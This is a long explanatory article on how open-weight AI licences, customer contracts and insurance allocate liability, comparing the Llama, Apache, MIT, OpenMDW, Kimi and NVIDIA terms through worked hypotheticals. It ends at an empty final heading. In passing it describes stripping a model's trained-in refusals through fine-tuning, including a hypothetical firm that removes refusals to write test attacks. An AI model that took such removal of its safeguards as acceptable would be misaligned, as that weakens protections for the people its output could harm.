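# How enterprise contracts allocate liability for open-weight AI models

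## The parties, the model and the kinds of loss

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone may download and run, whether or not its training data and code are public. Companies increasingly adapt such models and build them into their own products, often without dealing with the organisation that trained them. If a model then exposes a patient's file or gives a customer an answer that causes heavy losses, somebody has to bear the cost. Licences, vendors' promises, customer contracts and insurance policies settle much of this allocation in advance. The general law of liability governs the rest, some of which contracts cannot override.

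### The model and its safeguards

A language model works on tokens, small pieces of text such as a word or part of one. It calculates which token should follow those in the request, adds that token and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The weights are the numbers the model learned in training and uses in that calculation. Small models have fewer than a billion weights and the biggest have nearly three trillion, according to *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026).

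The law firm Cooley, in *Unlocking the Weights*, warns companies not to confuse open weights with open source. Most open-source software comes under a few standard licences that lawyers know well, while developers of open-weight models increasingly write their own terms. These developers usually don't disclose their training data either. None of the sixteen notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the account of training data that the usual definition of open source requires. A company that downloads the weights often can't check what the model was trained on, which is a problem if a publisher later complains.

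Fine-tuning is further training that changes the weights to suit a task. An insurer might collect ten thousand of its past claim letters and have the model predict each one, token by token. After each batch, the training software adjusts the weights slightly so that the next predictions are closer to the real letters. The result is a new file of weights that preserves most of the old model's behavior and adds some new behavior.

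A safeguard is anything that reduces harmful output. Developers train some safeguards into the weights by showing the model dangerous requests paired with refusals until it refuses similar requests by itself. Other safeguards run outside the model. A filter, for example, is a separate program that checks a request before the model receives it, or an answer before the user does, and monitoring software keeps logs and flags suspicious accounts. The downloaded weights include the trained-in refusals but not the filters or monitoring software, so a company that runs the model itself has only the refusals unless it installs its own outside safeguards. Anyone who can change the weights can train the refusals out, and fine-tuning for an innocent purpose can weaken them by accident. A stripped model is one whose trained-in safeguards someone has deliberately removed.

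### The chain of parties

Six parties can be involved. The developer trains the model and releases its weights. A modifier fine-tunes or otherwise alters them. A host runs the model on its own machines and sells access to it. The deploying company uses the model in its operations or products, and it may sell those products to a business customer. The injured outsider is someone who agreed to nothing but is harmed, such as a passer-by or a job applicant whom a screening tool wrongly rejects.

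| Link | Usual contract |
|---|---|
| Developer and whoever downloads the weights | A public licence on standard terms, normally without negotiation |
| Modifier and deploying company | A service contract if the company hired the modifier; only a licence if it downloaded the modified weights |
| Host and deploying company | Terms of service, which large customers can sometimes negotiate |
| Deploying company and business customer | A customer contract, often negotiated |
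| Any of these businesses and its insurer | An insurance policy |
| Any of these businesses and the injured outsider | Normally none |

The developer normally has no contract with the business customer, so the customer usually claims against the company that deployed the model. That company can then recover the loss from the host, the modifier or the developer only if its own contract with that party gives it a right to claim.

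Real chains are often shorter than six, and the same weights can put two companies in quite different positions. Some developers, such as the Chinese firms DeepSeek and Moonshot, also act as hosts of their own models. A company that buys access from them has terms of service with the developer itself. Its competitor may prefer self-hosting, which means running the downloaded weights on machines it owns or controls, and then it has only the licence. (A rented server counts as self-hosting if the company loads and runs the model on it. The rental contract usually covers the server and leaves the model's answers alone.)

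According to Cooley, a company that hosts a model itself is responsible for access controls, maintenance, monitoring, safeguards against inappropriate content, fixing security flaws, and complying with privacy and breach-notification rules. A third-party host may offer contractual protection and support for some of these responsibilities. A self-hosting company may have no indemnity from a provider for infringing, harmful, inaccurate or discriminatory outputs.

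The modifier is the hardest party to identify. In a September 2026 survey of 400 decision-makers at American companies, the share of AI developers who do post-training, which includes fine-tuning, had risen from 6% to 10% in a year, and 91% of those relied on outside partners. The figures come from the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, as reported in 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026). A partner may do only part of the work. The coding company Cursor, one of the survey report's own examples, built on a Chinese open-weight model and used the host Fireworks to run the model during training. Other companies use no partner and download weights that a stranger has already modified. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, holds more than three million models, as Gillin reports. Cooley advises checking the origin and licensing history of any such file as far as possible, which suggests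 that this information is not always available.

### The kinds of loss

Contracts and insurance policies treat each type of harm differently. A vendor may promise to cover one type and not mention another.

Copyright claims may concern a model's training or its output. An author or publisher may object that the developer trained the model on protected work, but Cooley observes that these suits generally involve developers rather than the companies that deploy the models. Deploying companies face more risk from output that resembles protected text, pictures or code.

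A model can cause bodily injury only if its output affects the physical world, for example through a wrong dose or a bad instruction to a machine. People outside the contract have better-established rights over bodily injury than over any other kind of loss, and businesses commonly insure against both injury and property damage under a standard general liability policy. For an office tool, financial loss is probably more common, such as when the model misreads a contract or quotes the wrong price. Courts in many countries hesitate to let people outside the contract sue over purely financial loss caused by carelessness, so the contract matters more for these losses.

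Discrimination claims come from people whom a system treats worse because of race, sex, age or another protected trait, typically in hiring, lending or housing. The claimant will usually pursue the employer or lender that used the tool first. In a data breach, a company can incur much of the cost before anyone sues, because it has to investigate the breach, notify people and repair its systems. A company that hosts the model itself can keep prompts and records on its own systems, but it is then responsible for securing those systems.

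Regulatory fines differ from other losses because they go to the state and are meant to punish. Some legal systems therefore refuse to enforce a promise or an insurance policy that shifts a fine to someone else. A deploying company may also have to meet its own duties with less information than it would like. As Cooley explains, the European Union's AI Act exempts developers of open-source general-purpose models from certain duties to document the model and inform downstream companies. Those developers must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

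One mistake can cause several of these losses at once. A hiring tool that rejects older applicants may lead to discrimination claims, a fine and a dispute with the business customer that paid for the tool.

### What each legal device does to a loss

Suppose a software company runs an open-weight model inside a maintenance assistant and sells it to a factory for $100,000 a year. The assistant gives the wrong pressure setting for a boiler. The boiler fails, and the factory loses $500,000 of production. A visiting delivery driver is burned, sues the factory and wins $300,000.

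A disclaimer is a clause denying promises about quality or fitness. If the customer contract disclaims the accuracy of the assistant's answers, the factory can't recover damages for its lost production by arguing that the software company promised correct settings.

The factory may have another argument if the software company promised to have an engineer review every pressure setting but did not. The limitation of liability would then matter. This clause usually appears beside the disclaimer and caps what one party can recover from the other, often at a sum such as one year's fees. The factory would win, but it would collect only $100,000 and bear the other $400,000 itself.

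An indemnity is a promise to pay another party's losses from specified claims, often including the cost of legal defence. If the software company indemnified the factory against injury claims by outsiders, it pays the driver's $300,000 and, if the indemnity covers legal defence, the factory's legal fees. Whether the $100,000 limit also applies to the indemnity depends on the contract's wording, which the two sides may negotiate at length.

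If the software company is insured, its insurer pays the $300,000, minus any deductible, unless an exclusion applies. An exclusion removes a class of claims from a policy or an indemnity, so one for harm caused by AI output would leave the software company to pay the full amount. If the software company cannot pay, the factory still owes the driver and must cover the shortfall itself.

The disclaimer and the limitation leave the loss with the factory, and the indemnity and the insurance policy move it to someone else, but none of them reduces the cost of the accident.

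The driver signed no contract. Under the rule of privity, a contract creates rights and duties only for the parties who agreed to it, with some exceptions, so the software company's disclaimer and $100,000 limit do not reduce the driver's claim. The driver could also sue the software company directly, or conceivably the developer, if the general law of accidents provides grounds. Privity also means that if a host had promised the software company an indemnity, the factory normally could not enforce that promise.

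### How much companies use open-weight models

The most striking figures come from Vercel, a cloud company whose AI Gateway passes requests from its customers' applications to many models. Gillin reports that open-weight models rose from 7% of the token traffic Vercel observed in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026. In October, heise online (2026) reported that the share had passed 70%. Most of the increase came after spring. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) gives 11% for April and 29% for June. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026), which covers a later index, gives 13% for April. Vercel warns that it may revise past months, so the exact slope is a little uncertain, but the share is clearly rising.

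These are shares of text volume, and the open-weight share of spending is much smaller. In August it was an estimated 14% on the gateway, from which Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead*, calculates that a closed-weight token cost about 7.8 times as much as an open-weight one. In June, open-weight models had 29% of the tokens, but Vercel found that roughly one in eight of its enterprise customers ran one in production. Agents, which are programs that call a model repeatedly to finish a task, explain part of the gap between text volume and ordinary use. On OpenRouter, another gateway, the average agent request in October carried 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for a human request, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026).

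Self-hosting is the bigger omission for questions of liability. A company that runs downloaded weights on its own servers has little reason to send its requests through Vercel, and if it doesn't, its tokens aren't counted. For the July data, Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) counts towards the open-weight share only four developers that serve their own models (DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai). The share is therefore conservative, because it leaves out open-weight models such as Qwen and Gemma running on other hosts. All the counted open-weight traffic also went to developers acting as hosts. If Vercel kept the same rule for August, the 56% is good evidence that businesses rely on open-weight models, but hardly any evidence of how many rely on the licence alone.

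Other counts also show open-weight models gaining share, but they differ widely on how large that share is. On OpenRouter, open-weight models rose from 31% of tokens in the first week of December 2025 to 78% in the week of November 23, 2026, though closed models still took nearly three-quarters of spending. The data company Databricks, which draws on more than 10,000 organisations, saw the share rise from 7.3% in July to a peak of about 33% in September, then slip to 30.9% by early November, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA en entreprise* (2026). That count covers only models that Databricks hosts, so again the deploying company was not running the model itself. Menlo Ventures estimated in *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) that open-source models had 19% of enterprise usage, up from 11% a year earlier, and 4% of spending. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, which sells closed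 models, but its usage estimate is not obviously out of line with the Databricks figure. For large companies, a share somewhere between a fifth and a third of tokens seems a safer guess than Vercel's majority.

Much of this use involves models from foreign developers. 观察者网 reports that in the Menlo data, 89% of American enterprises' spending on open-source models went to Chinese models, with 61% going to Moonshot's Kimi alone. An American company with a claim against such a developer would probably have to sue in a foreign court, or win at home and then try to collect overseas.

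In a September survey with 102 respondents, VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026) found that 27% of the enterprises that answered did not know, or could not say with confidence, which of their models were open-weight. Most of those running open-weight models could not say whether any came from a Chinese laboratory. The sample is small, but a company has to know which models it uses to know which licences it has accepted.

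## What open-weight licences say about liability

Downloaded weights normally come with a licence file, and most of these files are short and standard. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that 61.4% of 500 leading models had permissive open-source licences, which allow almost any use as long as redistributors keep the required notices. Apache 2.0 covered 223 models and the MIT licence covered 63. The count excludes Moonshot's modified MIT licence, although Moonshot's Kimi models led open-source spending by American enterprises in the Menlo survey.

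In all of these licences, the developer disclaims warranties and liability for the model. Meta's Llama licence also requires users to indemnify Meta against third-party claims arising from their use of the models.

### The disclaimers and damage limits

The Open Source Initiative's *The MIT License* provides software "as is", without warranty of any kind, and frees the authors from "any claim, damages or other liability" connected with the software or its use.

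A warranty is a promise about quality or rights, and the law sometimes implies one that the contract doesn't state. The Government of Canada's *Open First Whitepaper* explains that Ontario's Sale of Goods Act implies a promise that goods are merchantable (roughly, of ordinary saleable quality) and sometimes that they suit the buyer's purpose. American commercial law can imply a promise that goods don't infringe anyone's rights. Licence drafters name these implied promises to exclude them.

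*Apache License 2.0* (2004), as published in the SPDX licence catalogue, disclaims warranties in section 7 and excludes liability for all damages, direct and indirect, in section 8. Both sections apply unless the law requires otherwise or someone has agreed otherwise in writing. Section 8 gives "deliberate and grossly negligent acts" as an example of where the law may require liability.

The Linux Foundation steward of OpenMDW, a licence written for models, submitted version 1.1 to the Open Source Initiative for approval in August 2026. Dolan (2026) explained in *For Approval* that a model release mixes weights, code and documents, which different kinds of legal right may protect, and that older licences were designed for software. The OpenMDW disclaimer covers accuracy and hidden defects. The licence is still not widely used. *OpenMDW momentum shows the open AI stack taking shape* (cross,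 2026) counted 48 groups of releases from 12 groups of publishers.

Moonshot AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025), which covers Kimi K2, keeps the MIT disclaimer word for word and adds only a requirement that very large commercial users display the model's name. Moonshot dropped the "modified MIT" label when it released Kimi K3's weights in July 2026 (Willison, *27th July 2026*, 2026). The K3 licence also disclaims warranties for the model's output, in wording that Meta had already used in its *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024). This closes a small gap in the K2 licence, under which a user could argue that the disclaimer doesn't cover the model's answers because they are not part of "the Software".

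The current Llama terms are in Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025).

| Licence | Warranty | Limit on damages | Licensee's indemnity | Governing law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | None | No liability for any claim | None | Not stated |
| Apache 2.0 | None, unless the law requires it or someone agrees in writing | No damages, direct or indirect, with the same two exceptions | Only for a redistributor that sells its own warranty or accepts extra liability | Not stated |
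| OpenMDW-1.1 | None, including for accuracy and hidden defects | No liability for any claim | None | Not stated |
| Llama 4 | None, including for output, unless the law requires it | No lost profits or indirect losses; direct losses not mentioned | Any outsider's claim related to the licensee's use or distribution, without a cap | California, with exclusive jurisdiction for its courts |
| Kimi K2 (modified MIT) | None | No liability for any claim | None | Not stated |
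| Kimi K3 | None, including for output | No liability for any claim | None | Not stated |

Meta's limit on damages is the narrowest of the group. Suppose a company spends $40,000 correcting invoices that a Llama model got wrong, and loses a client whose business brought in $200,000 of profit a year. Section 4 rules out the lost profit. The $40,000 is arguably a direct loss, and section 4 does not mention direct losses. But this gap probably helps the company little in practice, because it would still have to show that Meta broke some duty, and in section 3 Meta disclaims every warranty and has the user assume "any risks" of using the output.

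A company can also lose its licence by suing over intellectual property. Under Apache, a licensee that brings a patent suit over the work loses the patent rights the licence gave it. Under OpenMDW-1.1, a licensee that sues over patents or copyright loses all its rights under the licence, unless the other side sued first. Meta's clause covers any claim that the model or its output infringes the licensee's intellectual property, so a publisher that found its books in a Llama model and sued would have to stop using the model.

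### From "we owe you nothing" to "you protect us"

A disclaimer affects only what the developer owes the licensee. If a third party sues the developer and wins, the developer pays, and nothing in the MIT licence lets it recover the money from the company that was running the model.

Some licences describe users as "solely responsible" for certain matters, which sounds like more than a disclaimer. Under Apache, users are responsible for deciding whether the work is appropriate for them. Under OpenMDW, they are responsible for clearing other people's rights in the model, which could include the copyrights of everyone whose writing went into the training data. The open-source lawyer Pamela Chestek objected to the OpenMDW paragraph during the Open Source Initiative's review. In *For Approval*, Chestek (2026) argued that if the paragraph imposes a duty, a licensee could lose the licence for failing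 to do the impossible.

Dolan replied that the paragraph allocates risk and imposes no duty. The drafters did not write "you shall clear". The list also includes investigating the model, and if that were a duty, every user would have to do it before any use. No known permissive licence requires that. Dolan's reading seems better. Chestek later accepted that a merely advisory paragraph would have the same legal effect as the usual "as is" wording. A company that is solely responsible in this sense bears its own losses but hasn't agreed to bear the developer's.

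The last sentence of section 5 of the Llama licence requires the licensee to "indemnify and hold harmless" Meta against any third party's claim "arising out of or related to your use or distribution" of the model. This obligation has no cap and applies even if the licensee did nothing wrong. Some companies write softer versions. *Provision record* (2026), from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in online terms, includes another company's indemnity that, where the law requires, does not apply if the customer was not negligent at all. ConductAtlas captured Meta's sentence, without any such exception, in October 2026.

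Meta also left out the procedural terms that usually come with a negotiated indemnity, such as prompt notice of the claim and a say in any settlement. California's Civil Code supplies some default terms. Unless the contract shows a different intention, an indemnity against claims covers the reasonable cost of defending them, and the party that gave it must take over the defence on request.

Every host, modifier and deploying company that uses or distributes the same Llama model owes Meta an indemnity for its own part. The licence also appears to bind buyers of finished products. It exempts anyone who receives the model inside an "integrated end user product" from section 2, which concerns companies with more than 700 million monthly users, and this exemption implies that the other sections apply. A factory that buys a maintenance assistant containing Llama weights may therefore have agreed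 to indemnify Meta without seeing the licence, though a court might well refuse to enforce that.

### When the fault was already in the weights

Suppose a chain of hardware shops runs an unmodified Llama 4 model as a help line. A customer asks what to add to bleach to clear a drain, and the model recommends an acid. The mixture gives off chlorine gas, which injures a visitor in the next room. Tests show that the weights Meta released produce the same advice on any machine.

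The visitor, who never accepted the licence, sues both companies. Assume the court awards $300,000 and holds Meta responsible for $200,000 and the retailer for $100,000. Each company also spends $150,000 on lawyers.

If the model had been released under an MIT or Apache licence, the developer would pay $350,000 in total and the retailer $250,000. The retailer could not use the licence to recover any of its $250,000, even though the developer was mostly at fault. Under the Llama licence, Meta can demand its $350,000 from the retailer, which would then pay the whole $600,000. If the court had cleared Meta completely, the retailer might still owe Meta's legal costs, because the indemnity covers claims whether or not they succeed.

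The wording of section 5 strongly favours Meta, because the visitor's claim arose out of the retailer's use of the model and the section has no exception for faults in the weights as released. The retailer's best answer is *Rossmoor Sanitation v. Pylon* (1975), in which the California Supreme Court explained that an indemnity generally doesn't cover the protected party's active negligence unless it mentions that party's own negligence. Active negligence means the party's own careless acts, rather than a mere failure to notice someone else's. The court added that the contract's wording and the circumstances matter more than whether the negligence is labelled active. Choosing the training data and releasing the weights were Meta's own acts, so the rule could well defeat the indemnity here. It would help the retailer less if the visitor won without proving negligence, as product liability law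 sometimes allows.

The retailer has two weaker arguments. The first is that the indemnity may cover only infringement claims, because it appears under the heading "Intellectual Property", directly after a sentence about infringement suits. California courts can resolve ambiguity against the party that wrote the contract, but "any claim by any third party" is not very ambiguous. The second argument applies only if the licence has ended, for instance because Meta terminated it over a breach of the *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025). The retailer could then argue that the indemnity ended too, because it is in section 5 and the licence lists only sections 3, 4 and 7 as surviving termination. Meta would answer that the retailer's obligation arose from use while the licence was in force.

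Even an enforceable indemnity will leave Meta bearing its own share of the liability if the retailer has few assets and no insurance that covers the indemnity.

### Selling a warranty on someone else's model

Section 9 of the Apache licence lets anyone who redistributes a model charge a fee for support, a warranty or an indemnity. A bank that wants another company to accept liability for an Apache-licensed model could therefore buy that commitment from a redistributor. The redistributor may make the commitment only on its own behalf, and must indemnify the developer and other contributors against any liability that results from it.

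Suppose a consultancy fine-tunes such a model and sells the new weights to the bank for $80,000, with a promise to cover copyright claims up to $1 million. A novelist sues the bank over a passage in the model's output, and the consultancy pays. It can't recover the money from the developer, because section 8 rules out damages of every kind. If the bank also sues the developer, arguing that the consultancy's promise binds everyone who worked on the model, the consultancy has to defend the developer and cover any loss.

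If the novelist sues the developer directly for copying the novel during training, the claim does not depend on anything the consultancy promised. Section 9 of the Apache licence makes a redistributor answer only for the consequences of its own promises, so it does not apply and the developer bears the cost. Under the Llama licence, Meta could at least argue that such a claim was "related to" the consultancy's distribution. If that argument succeeded, the consultancy would be answerable for Meta's conduct.

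Section 9 applies "while redistributing", and it is unclear whether a host that sells only the model's answers is redistributing it. The Government of Canada's paper treats network access as a separate trigger from distribution, one that only some open-source licences use. On that view, a host can sell a warranty without owing the developer the section 9 indemnity. MIT and OpenMDW have no equivalent clause, so a seller can add a promise of its own without owing the developer anything for doing so.

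The risk is still hard to judge. The consultancy usually has no more access to the training data than the bank does, so it has good reason to keep its promise narrow and cap its liability.

### Whether a court would enforce the clauses

The analysis so far assumes that the licence binds the company that downloaded the weights. Meta's terms take effect when someone clicks "I Accept" or uses the model, and OpenMDW's terms take effect when someone exercises the rights they grant. The MIT and Apache licences have no comparable acceptance clause.

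Clicking a button beside visible terms is good evidence of agreement, and stronger evidence than downloading alone. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), a federal appeals court applying California law refused to hold users to terms that they would have seen only by scrolling past the download button. A company that gets Llama from Meta has probably clicked to accept the licence, but one that downloads a stranger's modified copy may have seen only a file name. The Llama licence is also written on the assumption that the person accepting it has authority to bind their employer, which an engineer trying out models may not have.

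A lack of assent weakens the indemnity much more than the disclaimer. Without a contract, the licensee has promised Meta nothing and owes it no indemnity. But Meta has probably made no promises either, so a licensee that wants to sue it must rely on the general law of negligence or product liability. A prominent "as is" notice may still count against the licensee there, since it suggests that the licensee knew it was taking a risk.

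Copyright is the other possible foundation. If copyright protects the weights, nobody may copy them without permission, and the developer can attach conditions to that permission. If it doesn't, a company that never agreed to the licence may not need one. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, give two reasons to doubt that American copyright covers weights. The weights are numbers set by a training process, with little direct human authorship. They are also functional, and the Copyright Act excludes processes and methods of operation. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) leaves the question open, because people choose the data, the algorithm and the settings, and those choices might amount to authorship. If the weights are in effect a compressed copy of the training set, the copyright in them may belong partly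 to the people who created the training data.

No court has settled whether copyright protects model weights. Chestek wrote that binding users to a model licence may be "easier said than done", but pointed out that database rights might apply and that most releases include code and documents that copyright does protect. A company that takes the whole package therefore probably needs the licence for some of it. If the company clicked "I Accept", Meta can also sue for breach of contract, whether or not the weights are protected.

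Even a valid contract cannot exclude all liability. Under section 1668 of California's Civil Code, a contract can't exempt a party from liability for its own fraud or wilful injury. In *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007), the state's Supreme Court held that a release of liability for future gross negligence is also generally unenforceable. Gross negligence is, roughly, an extreme departure from ordinary care. A developer might commit it by releasing a model for pharmacies after its own tests had repeatedly shown it recommending fatal doses. The case concerned a child's death at a summer camp, so it is less certain that the rule applies to a software licence between businesses.

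German law is stricter about standard terms, which one side drafts for repeated use. A clause excluding liability for gross negligence or for negligently caused bodily injury is void against consumers, and courts apply much the same rule between businesses. Courts strike out the whole of an excessive clause and apply the statute instead, rather than keeping the lawful part, and a phrase such as "unless required by applicable law" may not save it. However, German lawyers often compare a free licence to a gift, and under the Civil Code a giver is liable only for intent and gross negligence. A developer whose entire disclaimer is struck out could therefore still owe nothing for ordinary negligence.

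In the UK, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 prevents a business from excluding liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence. A business can exclude liability for other losses from negligence only if the exclusion is reasonable. Because a licensee company does not itself suffer injury, its dispute with the developer would depend mostly on whether the exclusion was reasonable, and having paid nothing for the licence would greatly weaken the licensee's case. The Act also exempts contracts so far as they create or transfer intellectual property rights, so it is somewhat unclear how the Act applies to a model licence.

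These limits matter only if the law that contains them governs the licence. Meta chose California law, and courts usually respect such a choice between businesses. The other licences in the table do not specify a governing law, which the Government of Canada's paper describes as equal uncertainty for both sides. European courts would often apply the law of the licensor's home country, so the German rules would most clearly affect a German developer. The same approach would point to Chinese law for Kimi. China's Civil Code voids clauses that exclude liability for injuring the other party, or for damaging its property deliberately or through gross negligence, so Moonshot's exclusion of all liability is probably not fully enforceable there.

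### The case for disclaimers

Defenders of these clauses argue that free release would otherwise carry unlimited risk. If 100,000 companies run the same free model and each loses $10,000 to the same fault, the losses come to $1 billion, and the developer has earned nothing from the licences. Unlike a seller, a developer that has published its weights can't raise its price or turn away customers with dangerous uses, and it can't recall the copies. If the law made developers liable, they argue, universities and small laboratories would have to stop publishing weights, and only companies rich enough to absorb the risk could continue. The deploying company knows what it wants the model for, so it can test the model on that task and buy a warranty from someone if it wants one.

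This argument is persuasive for a university but less so for a large company that publishes weights as part of its business. Moonshot requires a company that sells access to K3 to sign a separate agreement if its group's revenue exceeds $20 million over twelve months, so Moonshot can identify some of its largest users and negotiate price and liability with them. The deploying company also doesn't always know more than the developer, because it usually can't check the training data. The law firm Reed Smith pointed out in July 2026 that the deploying company may still bear the risk if the developer used copyrighted work without permission.

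The argument also supports a disclaimer better than it supports an indemnity. The Llama licence doesn't remove the unlimited risk, and a licensee with ten employees may have agreed to bear it for Meta. Meta could reply that a disclaimer doesn't stop claims by outsiders, and that it shouldn't have to pay when a stranger uses a free model recklessly. But an indemnity limited to claims caused by the licensee's own changes and choices would have solved that problem, and Meta's is much broader.

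## Licence clauses that require users to keep safeguards

Disclaimers and indemnities determine who pays for harm after it happens. Some developers also use the licence to make harm less likely, by forbidding users to use the model for dangerous purposes or weaken its safeguards.

### Banning a use and protecting a safeguard

An acceptable use policy lists uses that a developer or host forbids, such as writing malware or impersonating a real person. A guardrail clause, named after NVIDIA's term for a safeguard, forbids users from disabling or weakening the model's safeguards, whatever their purpose.

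Suppose a security company trains a model to stop refusing requests, then uses it to write test attacks on the company's own servers. The company complies with a licence that bans only attacks on other people's systems, but it would breach a guardrail clause as soon as it removed the refusals, even if nobody was harmed. A fraudster who leaves every refusal in place but still gets the model to write convincing letters from a bank could breach a ban on harmful uses without breaching a guardrail clause. Meta's policy for Llama covers both cases because it bans a list of harmful uses and also forbids users to intentionally circumvent or remove safety measures.

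The usual penalty for either breach is losing the right to use the model. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* compares five policies, and none of their penalties compensates the victim. A breach can end the licence for Llama 4 or restrict the user's access to Gemma, DeepSeek or Stable Diffusion, while Alibaba's policy for Qwen provides for warnings and removal.

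A company that keeps running the model after losing its licence infringes copyright, if copyright protects weights at all. The developer could then ask a court to stop the use and award damages. If copyright does not protect weights, the developer has only a claim for breach of contract, and a developer that gave the model away will struggle to prove that the breach cost it any money.

A guardrail clause may also be easier to enforce through copyright than a use ban. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), a federal appeals court held that players who used a cheating program broke the game's terms but didn't infringe its copyright, because the rule they broke had nothing to do with copying or the owner's other exclusive rights. Using a model to write a fraudulent letter seems to be a similar kind of breach. But retraining the weights arguably creates a modified version of the model, which is a right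 copyright reserves to the owner. A developer can avoid the difficulty with use bans by terminating the licence first, since any later copying is then unlicensed.

### NVIDIA's guardrail clause

The chip maker NVIDIA also releases open-weight models. Its Open Model License of April 28, 2025 provided that users' rights "will automatically terminate" if they bypass or disable a safety guardrail in the model, or "reduce the efficacy of" one (NVIDIA, 2025). The licence also required users to follow NVIDIA's separate Trustworthy AI terms, which set rules on use.

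NVIDIA did not have to give notice or allow the user time to fix the breach. An earlier NVIDIA licence also had no "cure provision", a process for correcting a violation and keeping the licence, as the lawyer Kyle Mitchell pointed out in *NVIDIA Prismer License* (2023).

The phrase "reduce the efficacy of" covers a lot of ordinary work. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes an NVIDIA model on discharge letters. The original model refused 95 out of 100 requests for dangerous drug combinations, and the new one refuses 80. The hospital did not intend this and may not have tested for it. Read literally, the April text would end the hospital's licence when the training finished. The hospital could argue that a refusal learnt in training isn't a guardrail "contained in the Model", but that argument is probably weak because the licence defines the model to include its learnt weights.

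The clause also ends only the user's "rights under this Agreement", not the agreement itself. The hospital would therefore lose permission to use the model but apparently still have to indemnify NVIDIA as a licensee.

On October 24, 2025, NVIDIA softened the clause so that users lose their rights only if they remove a guardrail without replacing it with a "substantially similar Guardrail appropriate for your use case". The hospital could install a filter that blocks dangerous drug combinations and keep its licence. The security company would have more trouble, because a similar guardrail would block the attacks it wants to write. It could argue that an isolated network, open only to its own testers, is the appropriate guardrail for that use. The licence doesn't specify how similar the replacement must be or who decides. The new rule is still more sensible than the April one, since a company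 can often replace a weak refusal with a better filter.

In December 2025, NVIDIA issued a separate licence, closely based on Apache 2.0, for its Nemotron models. It has no guardrail clause and does not refer to the Trustworthy AI terms. The licence is irrevocable unless the user sues NVIDIA or anyone else, claiming that the model or its output infringes a patent or copyright.

NVIDIA switched licences in stages. It launched Nemotron 3 Super in March 2026 under the October licence, and VentureBeat warned companies that production teams had to monitor the guardrail clause as a "termination trigger". The catalogue page for NVIDIA's *Nemotron-3-Super-120B-A12B* now lists the Nemotron licence instead. On April 2, 2026, NVIDIA (2026) released a general Open Model Agreement with almost the same terms as the Nemotron licence.

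| NVIDIA's terms | If the user weakens a guardrail | Licensee's indemnity |
|---|---|---|
| Open Model License, April 2025 | Rights end automatically | Yes |
| Open Model License, October 2025 | Rights end automatically unless the user has a substantially similar guardrail | Yes |
| Nemotron Open Model License, December 2025 | No penalty | Yes |
| Open Model Agreement, April 2026 | No penalty | Yes |
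| OpenMDW-1.1, for new releases in four model families after May 2026 | No penalty | No |

NVIDIA's April 2026 agreement no longer sets rules for how users treat the safeguards, so the security company can remove them and keep its licence. But the company must still cover NVIDIA's loss if one of its test attacks escapes and damages a third party's network, and the third party sues NVIDIA.

NVIDIA has also dropped the indemnity for its newest models. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced on May 28 that NVIDIA would use OpenMDW-1.1 for future releases of Nemotron and three other model families. NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026) lists that licence for Nemotron 3 Ultra and all Nemotron 3.5 models. Nemotron 3 Nano and Super remain under the older Nemotron licence, so a company running both Super and Ultra owes NVIDIA an indemnity only for Super.

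Simplicity seems to be the only reason NVIDIA has given publicly. Its vice president Kari Briski said in the Linux Foundation's announcement that the company was helping to establish "a simpler, more consistent standard" for open models. That explains the choice of OpenMDW, but Briski did not mention guardrails, and the clause had already gone from the Nemotron licence five months earlier. NVIDIA may have found the clause unenforceable, or users may have disliked it, but either explanation is a guess. NVIDIA still uses such terms elsewhere. A separate licence for "community" models (NVIDIA, 2025) bans bypassing guardrails outright, and the version on NVIDIA's website contains the same ban.

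### How many models come with a use policy

Most popular models have no use restrictions that a court could easily enforce. *Current Model Cards* examines the documentation of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of January 11, 2026, for a licence, an acceptable use policy and words related to safety. It reports an explicit licence for 85% of the models and an acceptable use policy for 21.2%, or 106 models. For 17.8% of the 500, the policy was part of a custom licence, as with Llama. The other 3.4% were Google's Gemma models, which had a separate policy.

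These counts depend on some debatable choices. Qwen models made up 19.2% of the sample, but the researchers left out Alibaba's usage policy for them because neither the model cards nor the licences mention it. They also counted ten models under NVIDIA's open licence among the 61.4% with permissive licences. The version of that licence current in January 2026 probably still contained the October guardrail clause, which would make it less permissive than the label suggests.

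A separate policy may have little legal force, as with Qwen. Most Qwen models in the sample are licensed under Apache 2.0, which grants broad permission without requiring users to avoid harmful uses. The researchers argue that a separate policy therefore cannot take back part of that permission. Users may also never have seen the policy, the same problem that made the terms unenforceable in *Specht v. Netscape*.

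This argument is convincing for someone who only downloads the weights. If Alibaba made each user sign the policy first, it could sue that user for breach of a separate contract. But the user could pass the weights on under Apache 2.0 to someone who had signed nothing.

*Current Model Cards* proposes a revised Apache licence that attaches Meta's Llama 4 policy as an exhibit and applies it to the model, modified versions and their outputs. The licensor may terminate the licence immediately for a material breach. Anyone who redistributes the model must include the licence, so each recipient would at least receive the policy. The draft also defines derivative models to include fine-tuned and merged ones, so someone who modifies the model in these ways can't argue that the result isn't a derivative. But it doesn't give developers a new way to discover a breach.

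Brand and Lambert (2026) report in *Latest open artifacts (#24)* that Google and Meta have since switched to Apache 2.0, while leading Chinese developers have adopted more restrictive licences. MiniMax's licence for its M3 model, for example, prohibits certain uses. The 21.2% figure is therefore probably out of date, and the current figure could be higher or lower.

### Whether the restrictions reach the next user

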